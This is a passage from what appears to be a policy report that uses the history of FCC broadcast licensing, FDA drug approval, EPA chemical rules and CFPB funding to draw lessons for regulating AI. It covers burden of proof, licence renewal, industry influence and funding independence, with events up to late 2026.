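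The other station, KGEF in Los Angeles, belonged to a church whose minister, Robert Shuler, attacked local officials, Catholics and Jews on the air. In *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932) the same court held that taking away the station's licence was not censorship, since Shuler could still say what he liked elsewhere. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped Minnesota from closing a newspaper for similar attacks. Revolutions in Communication's *Early Regulations* calls Shuler "nothing more than a public irritant" and compares him to that newspaper's publisher. So even in its strictest years, the commission used its licensing power both to protect the public from a quack and to silence a critic of officials.

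### Rare refusals and two victories in 1969

In March 1946 the FCC published a 59-page statement of what it expected from stations, known as the Blue Book because of its cover. The FCC would look at local programmes, discussion of public issues and the amount of advertising, and compare a station's promises with its record. Broadcasters attacked this as censorship. The FCC never withdrew the Blue Book, but it never used it to refuse a renewal. WBAL in Baltimore, one of the stations the Blue Book had criticised, kept its licence in 1951 against a rival applicant.

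Renewal became routine. In 1967, in the FCC's *In the Matter of Renewal of Standard Broadcast Station Licenses*, the commissioners left a batch of radio renewals to their staff, over two dissents. The FCC's *Broadcast radio and television*, a chapter of a 2011 report on the media, counted well over 100,000 renewals in the agency's history and only four refusals for failing to meet programming duties. The count leaves out refusals on other grounds, such as lying to the commission. The low rate could also mean that the threat of refusal worked. A former news director in Indianapolis recalled that stations once accepted unprofitable news programmes as part of what they owed for a licence.

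A court forced the best known of the four refusals. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, presented only the segregationist side of arguments about race. Black residents and the United Church of Christ asked the FCC not to renew its licence. In 1965 the FCC declined to hear them and gave the station a one-year licence. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966) that viewers could take part in renewal cases, which until then had been open mainly to competitors.

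The FCC held a hearing and renewed the licence for the full three years. Its examiner had dismissed a week-long study of the station's broadcasts as worthless and had put the burden of proof on the viewers. Burger (1969), in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC*, found a "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee" and cancelled the renewal. The court considered the FCC's conduct of the hearing "beyond repair", so it didn't send the case back. The right to take part that the viewers had won in 1966 worked as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would have hoped, but outsiders needed more than five years and two lawsuits to make the regulator act on one station.

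That same month, June 1969, the Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*. The doctrine, which the FCC had adopted in 1949, required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. A Pennsylvania radio station had refused free airtime to a writer whom a preacher had attacked in a broadcast. The Court ruled for the writer, reasoning that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so listeners' rights came before broadcasters' rights.

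### Retreat by the regulator

The FCC began to drop its detailed requirements in 1981, under a chairman appointed by President Carter. Radio stations no longer had to meet guidelines on how much non-entertainment programming they aired, limit their advertising or formally survey local needs. In 1983 a federal appeals court accepted most of these changes but objected to the end of detailed programme logs, because the FCC was relying on the public to report bad stations and the public needed those records to do so. President Reagan's chairman, Mark Fowler, who called television "a toaster with pictures", extended the changes to television in 1984.

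Fowler and a legal adviser, Daniel Brenner, had set out their reasoning in *A Marketplace Approach to Broadcast Regulation* (1982). They wanted the FCC to treat broadcasters as market competitors instead of public trustees, and to let audiences decide what counted as good service. Broadcasters would own the right to use their frequencies but pay a fee for it. Fowler expected many of them to prefer "the security of current regulation to true competition" and a fee. Broadcasters got most of the deregulation, but Congress did not impose the fee, even though the White House proposed one in every budget from 2006 to 2011.

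In 1987 both houses of Congress voted to write the Fairness Doctrine into statute, but Reagan vetoed the bill. Two months later the FCC abolished the doctrine, arguing that it made stations avoid controversy. Some evidence supported that argument. The newsreader Dan Rather remembered colleagues at a Houston radio station discussing how the FCC might react to a report, something journalists at the newspaper that owned the station never had to do. The FCC's 2011 chapter also opposed bringing the doctrine back.

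This episode exposes a weakness in Callander's argument for early delegation. Legislative obstacles were supposed to shield an agency from its industry, but in 1987 they protected an agency that was giving up its own rule, because its critics in Congress needed two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. The agency gave up the rule through reinterpretation, after a change of personnel had prepared the way.

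Congress also amended the law. In 1981 a budget law lengthened licences from three years to five for television and seven for radio, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 allowed eight years for both. A station that once would have faced eight reviews in 24 years now faces three. The 1996 act also ended the hearings in which a rival could compete for an existing station's licence. The FCC may now consider other applicants only after deciding not to renew the current holder's licence. It must renew if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse through lesser ones.

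In the renewals of 2004 to 2007, viewers and others challenged 213 of 1,772 television stations, about 12%. By 2011 the FCC's staff had rejected all but 45 of the challenges without a hearing, and those 45 were still pending. A Georgetown University study found that a decision took 568 days on average. Of more than 15,000 radio stations, ten were fined after challenges, and they too kept their licences. The staff first refused to renew the licence of a Virginia station that had been off the air for a year except for brief tests, but then changed their minds.

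Oversight between renewals was thin as well. Stations had to keep lists of programmes that dealt with local issues, but the FCC rarely saw the lists. One Midwestern station's list included a casting call for *America's Next Top Model*. To save staff time, the FCC let state broadcasters' associations arrange inspections, and almost half of television stations had joined the scheme by the end of 2010. The inspectors reported which stations passed but did not have to report which ones failed.

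### Why the standard weakened

The vague wording let the FCC lower the standard without asking Congress. It doesn't explain why the FCC wanted to, since the same words had supported the refusal to renew Brinkley's licence. Precise rules were no safer when the FCC had written them. From 1973, its staff could approve a television renewal on their own only if at least 10% of the station's programming was non-entertainment, and the commission deleted that guideline in 1984. The rule that stations must offer rival candidates equal time, which Congress put in the statute, has lasted longer.

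Audiences can also make a regulator reluctant to close a station. When the FCC gave WLBT its one-year licence, it cited Jackson's urgent need for a properly run station. But Brinkley lost his licence even though he was popular enough to come close to winning the governorship of Kansas in 1930. Viewers also need not lose a service when its owner loses the licence. A nonprofit group took over WLBT in 1971 and kept it running. For an AI regulator, the power to put a model under different management might therefore be easier to use than the power to switch it off.

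First Amendment doctrine better explains the loss of rules about content. *Red Lion* rested on the scarcity of frequencies, which looked less important as cable television spread, and in 1974 the Supreme Court refused to let Florida impose a similar right of reply on newspapers. The FCC said it was reluctant to refuse renewals because it was uncomfortable judging content and doubted its constitutional authority, and because some commissioners feared a fight with broadcasters. Yet the Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, so the FCC gave up more than judges required. First Amendment doctrine also can't explain why Congress lengthened licence terms and excluded rival applicants.

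Those two changes are much more consistent with industry influence. In January 1969 the FCC took a Boston television channel from its holder and gave it to a competitor. Broadcasters went to Congress, and Senator John Pastore introduced a bill to stop the FCC from considering rivals until it had found the existing station unfit. The bill failed, partly because citizens' groups opposed it as a way to protect stations like WLBT, but Congress adopted nearly the same rule in 1996. Members had reason to listen to broadcasters, since they all depended on local stations for coverage. The industry didn't always win, as the 1987 vote on the Fairness Doctrine shows. But the licence outlasted most of the duties attached to it, and broadcasters had an interest in losing those duties and in keeping a licence that shut competitors out of their frequencies.

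### The same power used against broadcasters

Even if officials seldom use a standing power, a government with other aims can still use it. President Nixon said privately in 1972 that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licences. Some of his supporters later challenged two of them, but the Post kept both stations.

Since 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has used the public-interest standard much more openly. In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale of CBS's parent company after the buyer promised to appoint someone to review complaints of bias. In September Carr said that broadcasters could deal with remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way", and ABC suspended Kimmel's show for several days. In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for license renewals not due until at least 2028. The order came a day after the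 president and his wife called for Kimmel's dismissal, and was the first of its kind to a major broadcaster in 50 years, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026).

The commission's legal case is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. In a public notice in May, the FCC (2026) pointed out that Congress has never removed the public-interest duty and that broadcasters pay nothing to use a resource worth billions of dollars. It argued that dropping procedures in the 1980s had left the duty intact, and it quoted the 1969 WLBT ruling in support. Carr told Fox Business that broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people" (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). The government also says the early review had nothing to do with Kimmel. Its lawyers told the court that the FCC needed information for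 an investigation into discrimination at Disney, ABC's owner (Jacobson, 2026, *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*).

Carr's defenders add that Democrats have made similar demands. Suhr's *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check* cites a 2018 letter in which a dozen Democratic senators said that alleged news distortion by Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster, affected its fitness to hold licences. But a letter from senators in the minority carries much less force than an order from the regulator.

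Critics say the FCC is punishing speech. The National Association of Broadcasters, whose members had gained most from the earlier leniency, called the early review "unprecedented". Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026) argues that Carr treats the public-interest standard as permission to interfere with the press. More than 140,000 comments supported the stations, according to *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review* (Patton, 2026). ABC had asked viewers to write, and Carr dismissed the campaign as a standard PR strategy (Shepardson, 2026, *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review*).

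On November 25 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, temporarily blocked the review. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that AliKhan counted eleven times in two years that the president had called for ABC to lose its licences, and found that Disney had answered every question in the discrimination inquiry. The government had argued that the lawsuit was premature because the FCC had not refused to renew any licence. AliKhan replied that the risk of losing a licence was enough to frighten "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

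As examples, ABC's lawyers said the network had put an interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of broadcasting it, and its talk show *The View* had stopped inviting candidates before the November elections. The FCC had influenced what viewers saw without taking away any licence. The tiny number of refusals over the years is therefore a poor measure of what the power can do in either direction. An AI licensing law with an equally vague standard could give officials similar leverage over models' output about politics.

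Commander (2026) reports in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* that Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, said the ruling exposed the agency as a "paper tiger". She may be too confident, because the order is preliminary and the FCC says it expects to win the case. ABC had also asked the judge to forbid any formal or informal action to pressure it over its programmes. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that AliKhan refused because the network had not specified what other threats it might face.

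## Drugs and chemicals: who must prove safety

Reactor builders and broadcasters need permission before they start, but firms can sell most products until the government proves something is wrong with them. The United States has used both arrangements for substances that can poison people. Since 1938, drug companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it. But under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that an industrial chemical already in use was dangerous before restricting it.

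### Two disasters and two drug laws

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but let companies sell new drugs without testing them. Officials had to find a bad product on the shelves and then win in court. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911) the Supreme Court held that the act didn't cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the government could prove intent to defraud.

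A bill to replace the act reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled under opposition from drug makers and advertisers. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze. According to the FDA, the mixture killed 107 people, many of them children. No law had required Massengill to test it. Inspectors could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it had none.

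The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this changed the FDA from a policing agency that mostly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones. But the act still let a company start selling 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected, according to American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment*.

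In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. If the agency did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling the drug in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer handling the application, distrusted the safety data and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Global Health NOW recounts that Merrell gave up after evidence emerged in late 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies abroad.

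Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry, mainly its prices, since 1959. In June 1962 the industry's allies in the Senate substantially weakened his reform bill. The Washington Post published Kelsey's story in July, and in October both houses unanimously passed a stronger version. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA had approved it. The final law did not restore Kefauver's proposals on patents, which would have cut prices.

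Drug making was already among the most profitable American industries in 1962, so this history counts against the view that authority must come before an industry grows. It also fits the scenario in which a scandal reopens the chance to legislate, though the scandal helped only with safety. But the FDA could hold up thalidomide because Congress had given it a weaker power 24 years earlier, and Kelsey's use of that power helped win the stronger one in 1962.

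Congress also refused to exempt older drugs. Government contractors reviewed the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, as Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes, and by 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Upjohn sued to keep Panalba, a widely prescribed antibiotic combination, on the market, but lost in *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970), where a federal appeals court held that commercial success was not substantial evidence that a drug worked.

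### How an application works

1. A company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA its plan for testing it in people. It may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. Human trials usually run in three phases. The first checks safety and dosage in a few dozen people, the second looks for signs of benefit in a few hundred patients, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands.
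3. The company submits the results, the proposed label and details of manufacturing. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review.
4. Doctors, chemists and statisticians at the FDA examine the data, and inspectors may visit the factory. The agency aims to finish in ten months, or six for drugs with priority.
5. The FDA approves the drug and its label, or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong.
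6. After approval, the FDA can require further studies and limit distribution, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains.

The FDA's silence still benefits the company at the first step, when few people are at risk, but not at the fifth. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but if it takes longer, the drug stays off the market. The company can sue over the delay, though a court would normally order the FDA to decide, not to approve the drug. Missing evidence therefore hurts the company, which is also best able to supply it.

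### Why the FDA kept its power

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's strength came from its reputation as much as from its legal powers. Doctors, medical researchers, patients and members of Congress came to see it as a competent protector, and its refusal to approve thalidomide was the best-known evidence. Politicians were wary of attacking the agency, and companies hesitated to fight it because its approval made doctors trust their products. The FDA also shaped how scientists think about evidence, and its three phases of trials became standard well beyond the United States.

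A legislature can't enact a reputation, so this protection differs from those in most AI proposals. Licensing gave the FDA unusual chances to earn one, because later events may vindicate a public refusal. The FDA also had professionals who watched its decisions closely, which the Federal Communications Commission lacked when it renewed licences by the thousand. But Carpenter's account covers only one agency and can't show how the FDA would have fared without thalidomide. A reputation for protecting people also gives officials a reason to be slow, because, as with reactors, the public seldom blames them for the harm that delay causes.

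### Lives and drugs lost to delay

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year for the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman concluded that consumers lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and put the net loss at 5 to 10% of what they spent on drugs. But introductions had begun to fall before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. The 1962 law may explain much of the decline, but not all of it.

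Dale Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, calculated that delays in approving drugs caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths a decade, while stricter American rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000. The calculation compares the United States with countries that had their own regulators, so it doesn't estimate how many people would die with no approval system. It also can't count dangerous drugs that companies dropped because they knew testing was required.

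The lives lost to delays in drug approval are hard to count. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker then withdrew it from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes and scarred their abdomens. Related drugs did turn out to save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell was right that delay did harm, but the FDA had reason to keep out the drug he picked.

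Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied the effects of the faster drug reviews that followed 1992, when companies began paying the FDA review fees. They estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. This is good evidence that the FDA had been too slow, partly because it had too few staff. The FDA still required the same kind of proof, so this isn't evidence that companies should be allowed to sell drugs without approval.

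### What the FDA conceded

AIDS patients made the same complaint far more effectively than economists had. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand earlier access to experimental drugs. A 1992 rule then created accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on an indirect measure, such as a blood count, on the condition that the company later confirms that patients benefit. The pressure came from people the FDA was supposed to protect, and they had a strong case.

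The weakness of accelerated approval is that a drug is hard to withdraw once it is on sale. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The trial meant to confirm its benefit failed in 2019, but the company fought to keep selling it, and the FDA did not remove it until 2023. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval.

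Congress also made concessions. A 1997 act allowed the FDA to accept one well-controlled trial with supporting evidence instead of the usual two. The Right to Try Act of 2018 let dying patients take drugs that had passed only the first phase of trials, without asking the FDA. The act changed little in practice, because the agency was already granting about 99% of such requests and companies may still refuse to supply the drug.

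The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 freed makers of vitamins and herbal products from proving safety or effectiveness before sale, after they had urged customers to write to Congress. The FDA must prove that a supplement poses a "significant or unreasonable risk" before banning it. The agency proposed limits on the stimulant ephedra in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, after linking it to 155 deaths. A judge then struck down the ban for low doses, and an appeals court restored it in 2006.

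Recent changes have come mostly from within the executive branch. In 2025 the health department announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs but promised to spare drug reviewers. That June the FDA offered decisions within one or two months on selected drugs that served national priorities. In February 2026 its leaders said that one main trial would normally be enough for approval, which the 1997 act already allowed. Many recent approvals had already rested on a single trial, so the effect may be modest. Opponents of strict drug regulation have now used exemptions, amendments, personnel changes and reinterpretation of the law, but none of these has removed the requirement that drugs be approved before sale.

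### Sixty-two thousand chemicals already in use

When the EPA began reviewing chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 were already on the market, and the Toxic Substances Control Act allowed them to stay. A company could keep selling one unless the EPA showed that it posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency also had to justify ordering tests, usually by showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. It often couldn't do so without the data the tests would have provided.

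GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that after a quarter of a century, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had used its main power to restrict five chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 1998 the EPA reviewed 2,863 substances that companies made or imported in the largest amounts. It found no public data on any of six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behaviour for 43% of them, and data on all six for only 7%.

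Congress itself banned one group of chemicals, the polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) used in electrical equipment. For any other ban, the agency had to build a case that would survive in court, and asbestos was the main test of whether it could.

### The asbestos ban of 1989

The EPA spent ten years on its asbestos rule and reviewed more than a hundred studies, even though everyone agreed that asbestos caused cancer. In 1989 it issued a staged ban on almost all products containing asbestos. It expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

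Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court threw out most of the rule. The act told the EPA to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), Judge Smith read this to mean that the agency had to start with the mildest option and work up, calculating the costs and benefits of each. The EPA had compared a ban only with existing rules, and had not estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save.

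Some of the court's other criticisms are hard to dismiss. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA had also declined to assess the danger from substitutes, although some were known carcinogens. But the EPA's own totals imply an average cost of roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, so the rule as a whole looks much more cost-effective than the pipe ban. The agency had also stopped counting lives saved after 2000, which understated the benefits.

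The EPA never repaired the rule. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long regarded the act as a dead letter after the decision, and GAO found in 2005 that the agency had last taken final action against an existing chemical under its main power in 1990. GAO told Congress in 2009 that the European Union and a number of other countries had largely banned asbestos.

Callander's race does not explain the EPA's defeat well, because the asbestos industry was shrinking. American asbestos use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 50,000 in the early 1990s, largely because sick workers sued and customers turned to other materials. The industry could still beat the EPA because the statute put a heavy burden of proof on the agency.

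### The 2016 reform and the return to court

Congress rewrote the act in 2016, with a House vote of 403 to 12. The chemical industry supported the change, partly because it wanted national rules to replace some of the growing number of state laws. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) explains that the EPA must now judge, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and must regulate it if it does. The agency still considers cost when choosing how to regulate, but the "least burdensome" test no longer applies. The EPA can exempt critical uses for a limited time.

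The reform came closer to drug-style approval for new chemicals, which companies can't make until the EPA has decided whether they are safe. GAO found in 2023 that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since 2016 and typically met its deadline for new chemicals less than 10% of the time. Old chemicals stay on sale during these delays, while new ones have to wait.

The courts have limited the new powers too. The EPA ordered Inhance, which treats plastic containers, to stop a process that produced long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. The Fifth Circuit set the orders aside in 2024 because the agency had used a power over new uses against a process the company was already using (Beveridge & Diamond, *What's New?*). *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* (Borst, 2024) reports that another court held that July that the EPA needs substantial evidence even to order tests. That ruling brings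 back part of the difficulty the reform was supposed to remove.

The largest loss came in September 2026, over methylene chloride, a solvent that has killed people stripping paint in enclosed spaces. President Trump's first administration had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of its 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026), and the EPA restricted it in 2024 under President Biden. The second Trump administration defended most of the rule in court, but in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* the Fifth Circuit struck down both the rule and the finding of risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) stresses that the court held the EPA to a more rigorous standard of evidence than ordinary agency rules must meet. Congress had kept that standard when it rewrote the rest of the act.

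In March 2024 the EPA again banned asbestos, this time covering the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type still in use. Some industries have years to phase it out. The agency considered reopening the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea in July. Chemical companies' associations sued, arguing that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and health groups sued, arguing that it didn't go far enough. On November 19, 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had properly shown a right to sue.

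*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls the EPA's rule the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. The industry associations had written barely more than a sentence on their right to sue, so the court never considered whether the EPA had enough evidence. The ban survived because of its opponents' mistake, and a future rule challenged by better-prepared opponents could meet the same fate as the methylene chloride rule.

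### How much the burden of proof explains

| Product | What someone must prove | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1938–1962 | The company: safety | On sale after 60 days |
| New drugs since 1962 | The company: safety and effectiveness | Off the market |
| Dietary supplements since 1994 | The FDA: significant or unreasonable risk | On the market |
| New chemicals, 1979–2016 | The EPA: possible or actual risk | On sale after 90 days |
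| New chemicals since 2016 | Nothing automatic: the EPA must decide, and can demand data | Off the market |
| Existing chemicals | The EPA: unreasonable risk | On the market |

Drugs and industrial chemicals differ in many ways besides the burden of proof. The FDA considers a few dozen wholly new drugs a year, while the EPA inherited tens of thousands of chemicals. Researchers can test a drug on volunteers in controlled trials, but they cannot ethically do that with asbestos, whose cancers take decades to appear. Doctors prescribe the drugs patients take and want reliable information about them. Few people know which solvents they have breathed, so the EPA never had a similar group to defend it.

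Comparisons within each agency remove some of these differences. By 2005 the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of over 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%, compared with five of the 62,000 older ones. Most of these actions were mild, and in almost half of them the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after the EPA had signalled that it would impose controls. But the same officials handled both groups under the same act, and they usually had no test data on the new chemicals either. A company that has not yet built a factory or found customers has less to lose by giving way. The FDA's long struggle over ephedra also suggests that established products are harder to restrict, although supplements are on average milder than drugs.

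Approval before sale seems to have made the FDA's authority more durable, because budget cuts and lawsuits can slow the agency without letting unapproved drugs onto the market. It also means that the agency's mistakes can harm patients who need a drug still under review. Supporters of an "FDA for AI" would also have to decide how to treat models already in use. If a licensing law covered only new models, the rest would stay in use without proof of safety, as the 62,000 chemicals did. Congress avoided this for drugs in 1962 by making companies defend products they were already selling, but the FDA then took more than twenty years to review them.

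## Independent funding and protection from dismissal

A licensing law gives firms a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, but it doesn't settle who pays the staff or who can dismiss its head. Congress has tried to protect regulators by giving them independent funding and limiting the president's power to dismiss their leaders, and the Trump administration has tested both protections since 2025.

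### Ways to pay for a regulator

Most federal agencies depend on money that Congress appropriates each year. If Congress doesn't do so in time, the agency must stop much of its work. Congress can also attach conditions, such as a ban on using the money to write a particular rule.

Congress can instead fund the regulator with money from another public body, or let it charge the firms it oversees. Fees don't necessarily remove the annual vote, because many fee laws let an agency spend what it collects only after Congress approves the amount.

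| Source of money | Example | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Congress, every year |
| Fees that Congress must release each year | FDA, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress, every year |
| Transfer from another public body | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Congress, by changing the law; the bureau's own head, by not asking |
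| Fees that the regulator collects and spends itself | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks | Congress, by changing the law; banks, by moving to another regulator |

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. To keep banks from using the yearly budget process to weaken it, Congress let the bureau's director draw the money it reasonably needed from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The yearly limit was 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted upwards over time.

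Payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding violated the Constitution, which allows the government to spend money only under an appropriation made by law. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a particular source for particular purposes. Congress could therefore fund an AI regulator in the same way.

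The ruling left Congress free to change the bureau's funding. In July 2025 a budget law lowered the limit from 12% to 6.5%, which NOTUS's *DOJ Says CFPB Must Get Its Funding From Congress* describes as cutting the bureau's funding nearly in half. Senate Republicans had first proposed zero, but the Senate parliamentarian found that this would need 60 votes, while a large cut needed only a simple majority.

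The bureau's own leadership was a more serious weakness. The bureau gets money only when its director requests it, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020 the president has been able to dismiss the director at will. Mick Mulvaney, who ran the bureau for part of Trump's first term, requested no money for one quarter in 2018 and spent the bureau's reserves instead. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head in February 2025 and did the same. He later asked the Justice Department whether he could lawfully request money at all.

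The 2010 law lets the bureau draw on the Fed's "combined earnings", but since 2022 the Fed had been paying out more in interest than it took in. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2025) concluded that "earnings" meant profits and that the bureau therefore had nothing to draw on. If the Fed receives $100 billion from its bonds and pays $110 billion in interest, it has earned $100 billion on the bureau's long-standing reading but nothing on the department's.

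Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the new reading in December 2025, calling it an "unsupported and transparent attempt" to starve the bureau of funds and evade an earlier order protecting it (Fortune, 2025). *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge, Edward Davila, permanently barred the bureau from relying on the opinion. Davila reasoned that the department's reading would cut off the money during economic upheaval, when consumers most need protection (quoted in Banking Dive). The administration has appealed. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that a third judge ruled against the administration in September.

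The administration's position has some serious legal support. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that Jackson's reading itself creates a constitutional problem over appropriations. But Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Funding Question Threatens to Upend New Deregulatory Agenda* reports that even federal judges in Texas who are often sceptical of agencies had declined to endorse the administration's theory. Congress could have avoided the dispute by writing "revenue" instead of "earnings", or by having the Fed transfer a set sum automatically.

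The lawsuits kept the bureau funded, but they couldn't make its leaders use the money to enforce the law. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its open examinations of firms and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. Almost 40% of the staff, 679 people, retired or otherwise left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026.

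Court orders did restrain layoffs at the CFPB. In June, a federal appeals court upheld an order against mass firings (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The administration's latest plan would eliminate 1,152 positions, or 67% of the workforce, leaving fewer than 600 people. In July, the bureau and its union agreed to put the plan on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

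The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its authority. Anyone who thinks it had overreached may welcome the change. But the bureau's special funding did not keep it strict once a president had chosen a head who opposed its earlier work, which matters to a legislature that wants strict regulation to last.

### Drug companies' fees

Drug companies disliked the FDA's slow reviews, and the agency lacked the staff to speed them up. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency promised to meet deadlines in return. By 1997 it aimed to decide 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months, a target it later shortened to 10. GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for ordinary drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

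A company now pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a drug application that includes clinical data, whether or not the agency approves the drug. In recent years fees have supplied nearly half of the agency's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. The law stops the FDA from collecting the fees if Congress's contribution falls below a set level. If legislators cut funding below that level, the FDA would therefore lose the industry's money as well, and companies would lose the fast reviews they pay for.

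Congress still has to release the fees every year. When Congress failed to pass a budget in October 2025, the FDA could not accept new drug applications that required a fee, although it could keep working with money left from earlier years.

The authority to charge fees also expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry and sends them to Congress. Because Congress is reluctant to let the money lapse, anyone with a complaint about the FDA can try to attach changes to the renewal bill. The 1997 renewal came in the same act that let the agency accept one main trial instead of two. But the 2007 renewal came with new powers to order safety studies and restrict how companies distribute a risky drug. The current authority runs until the end of September 2027, so Congress will have to revisit the agreement next year.

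The deadlines may have affected safety. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for those approved just before a deadline. However, withdrawals are rare, so the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that those drugs later had more safety problems.

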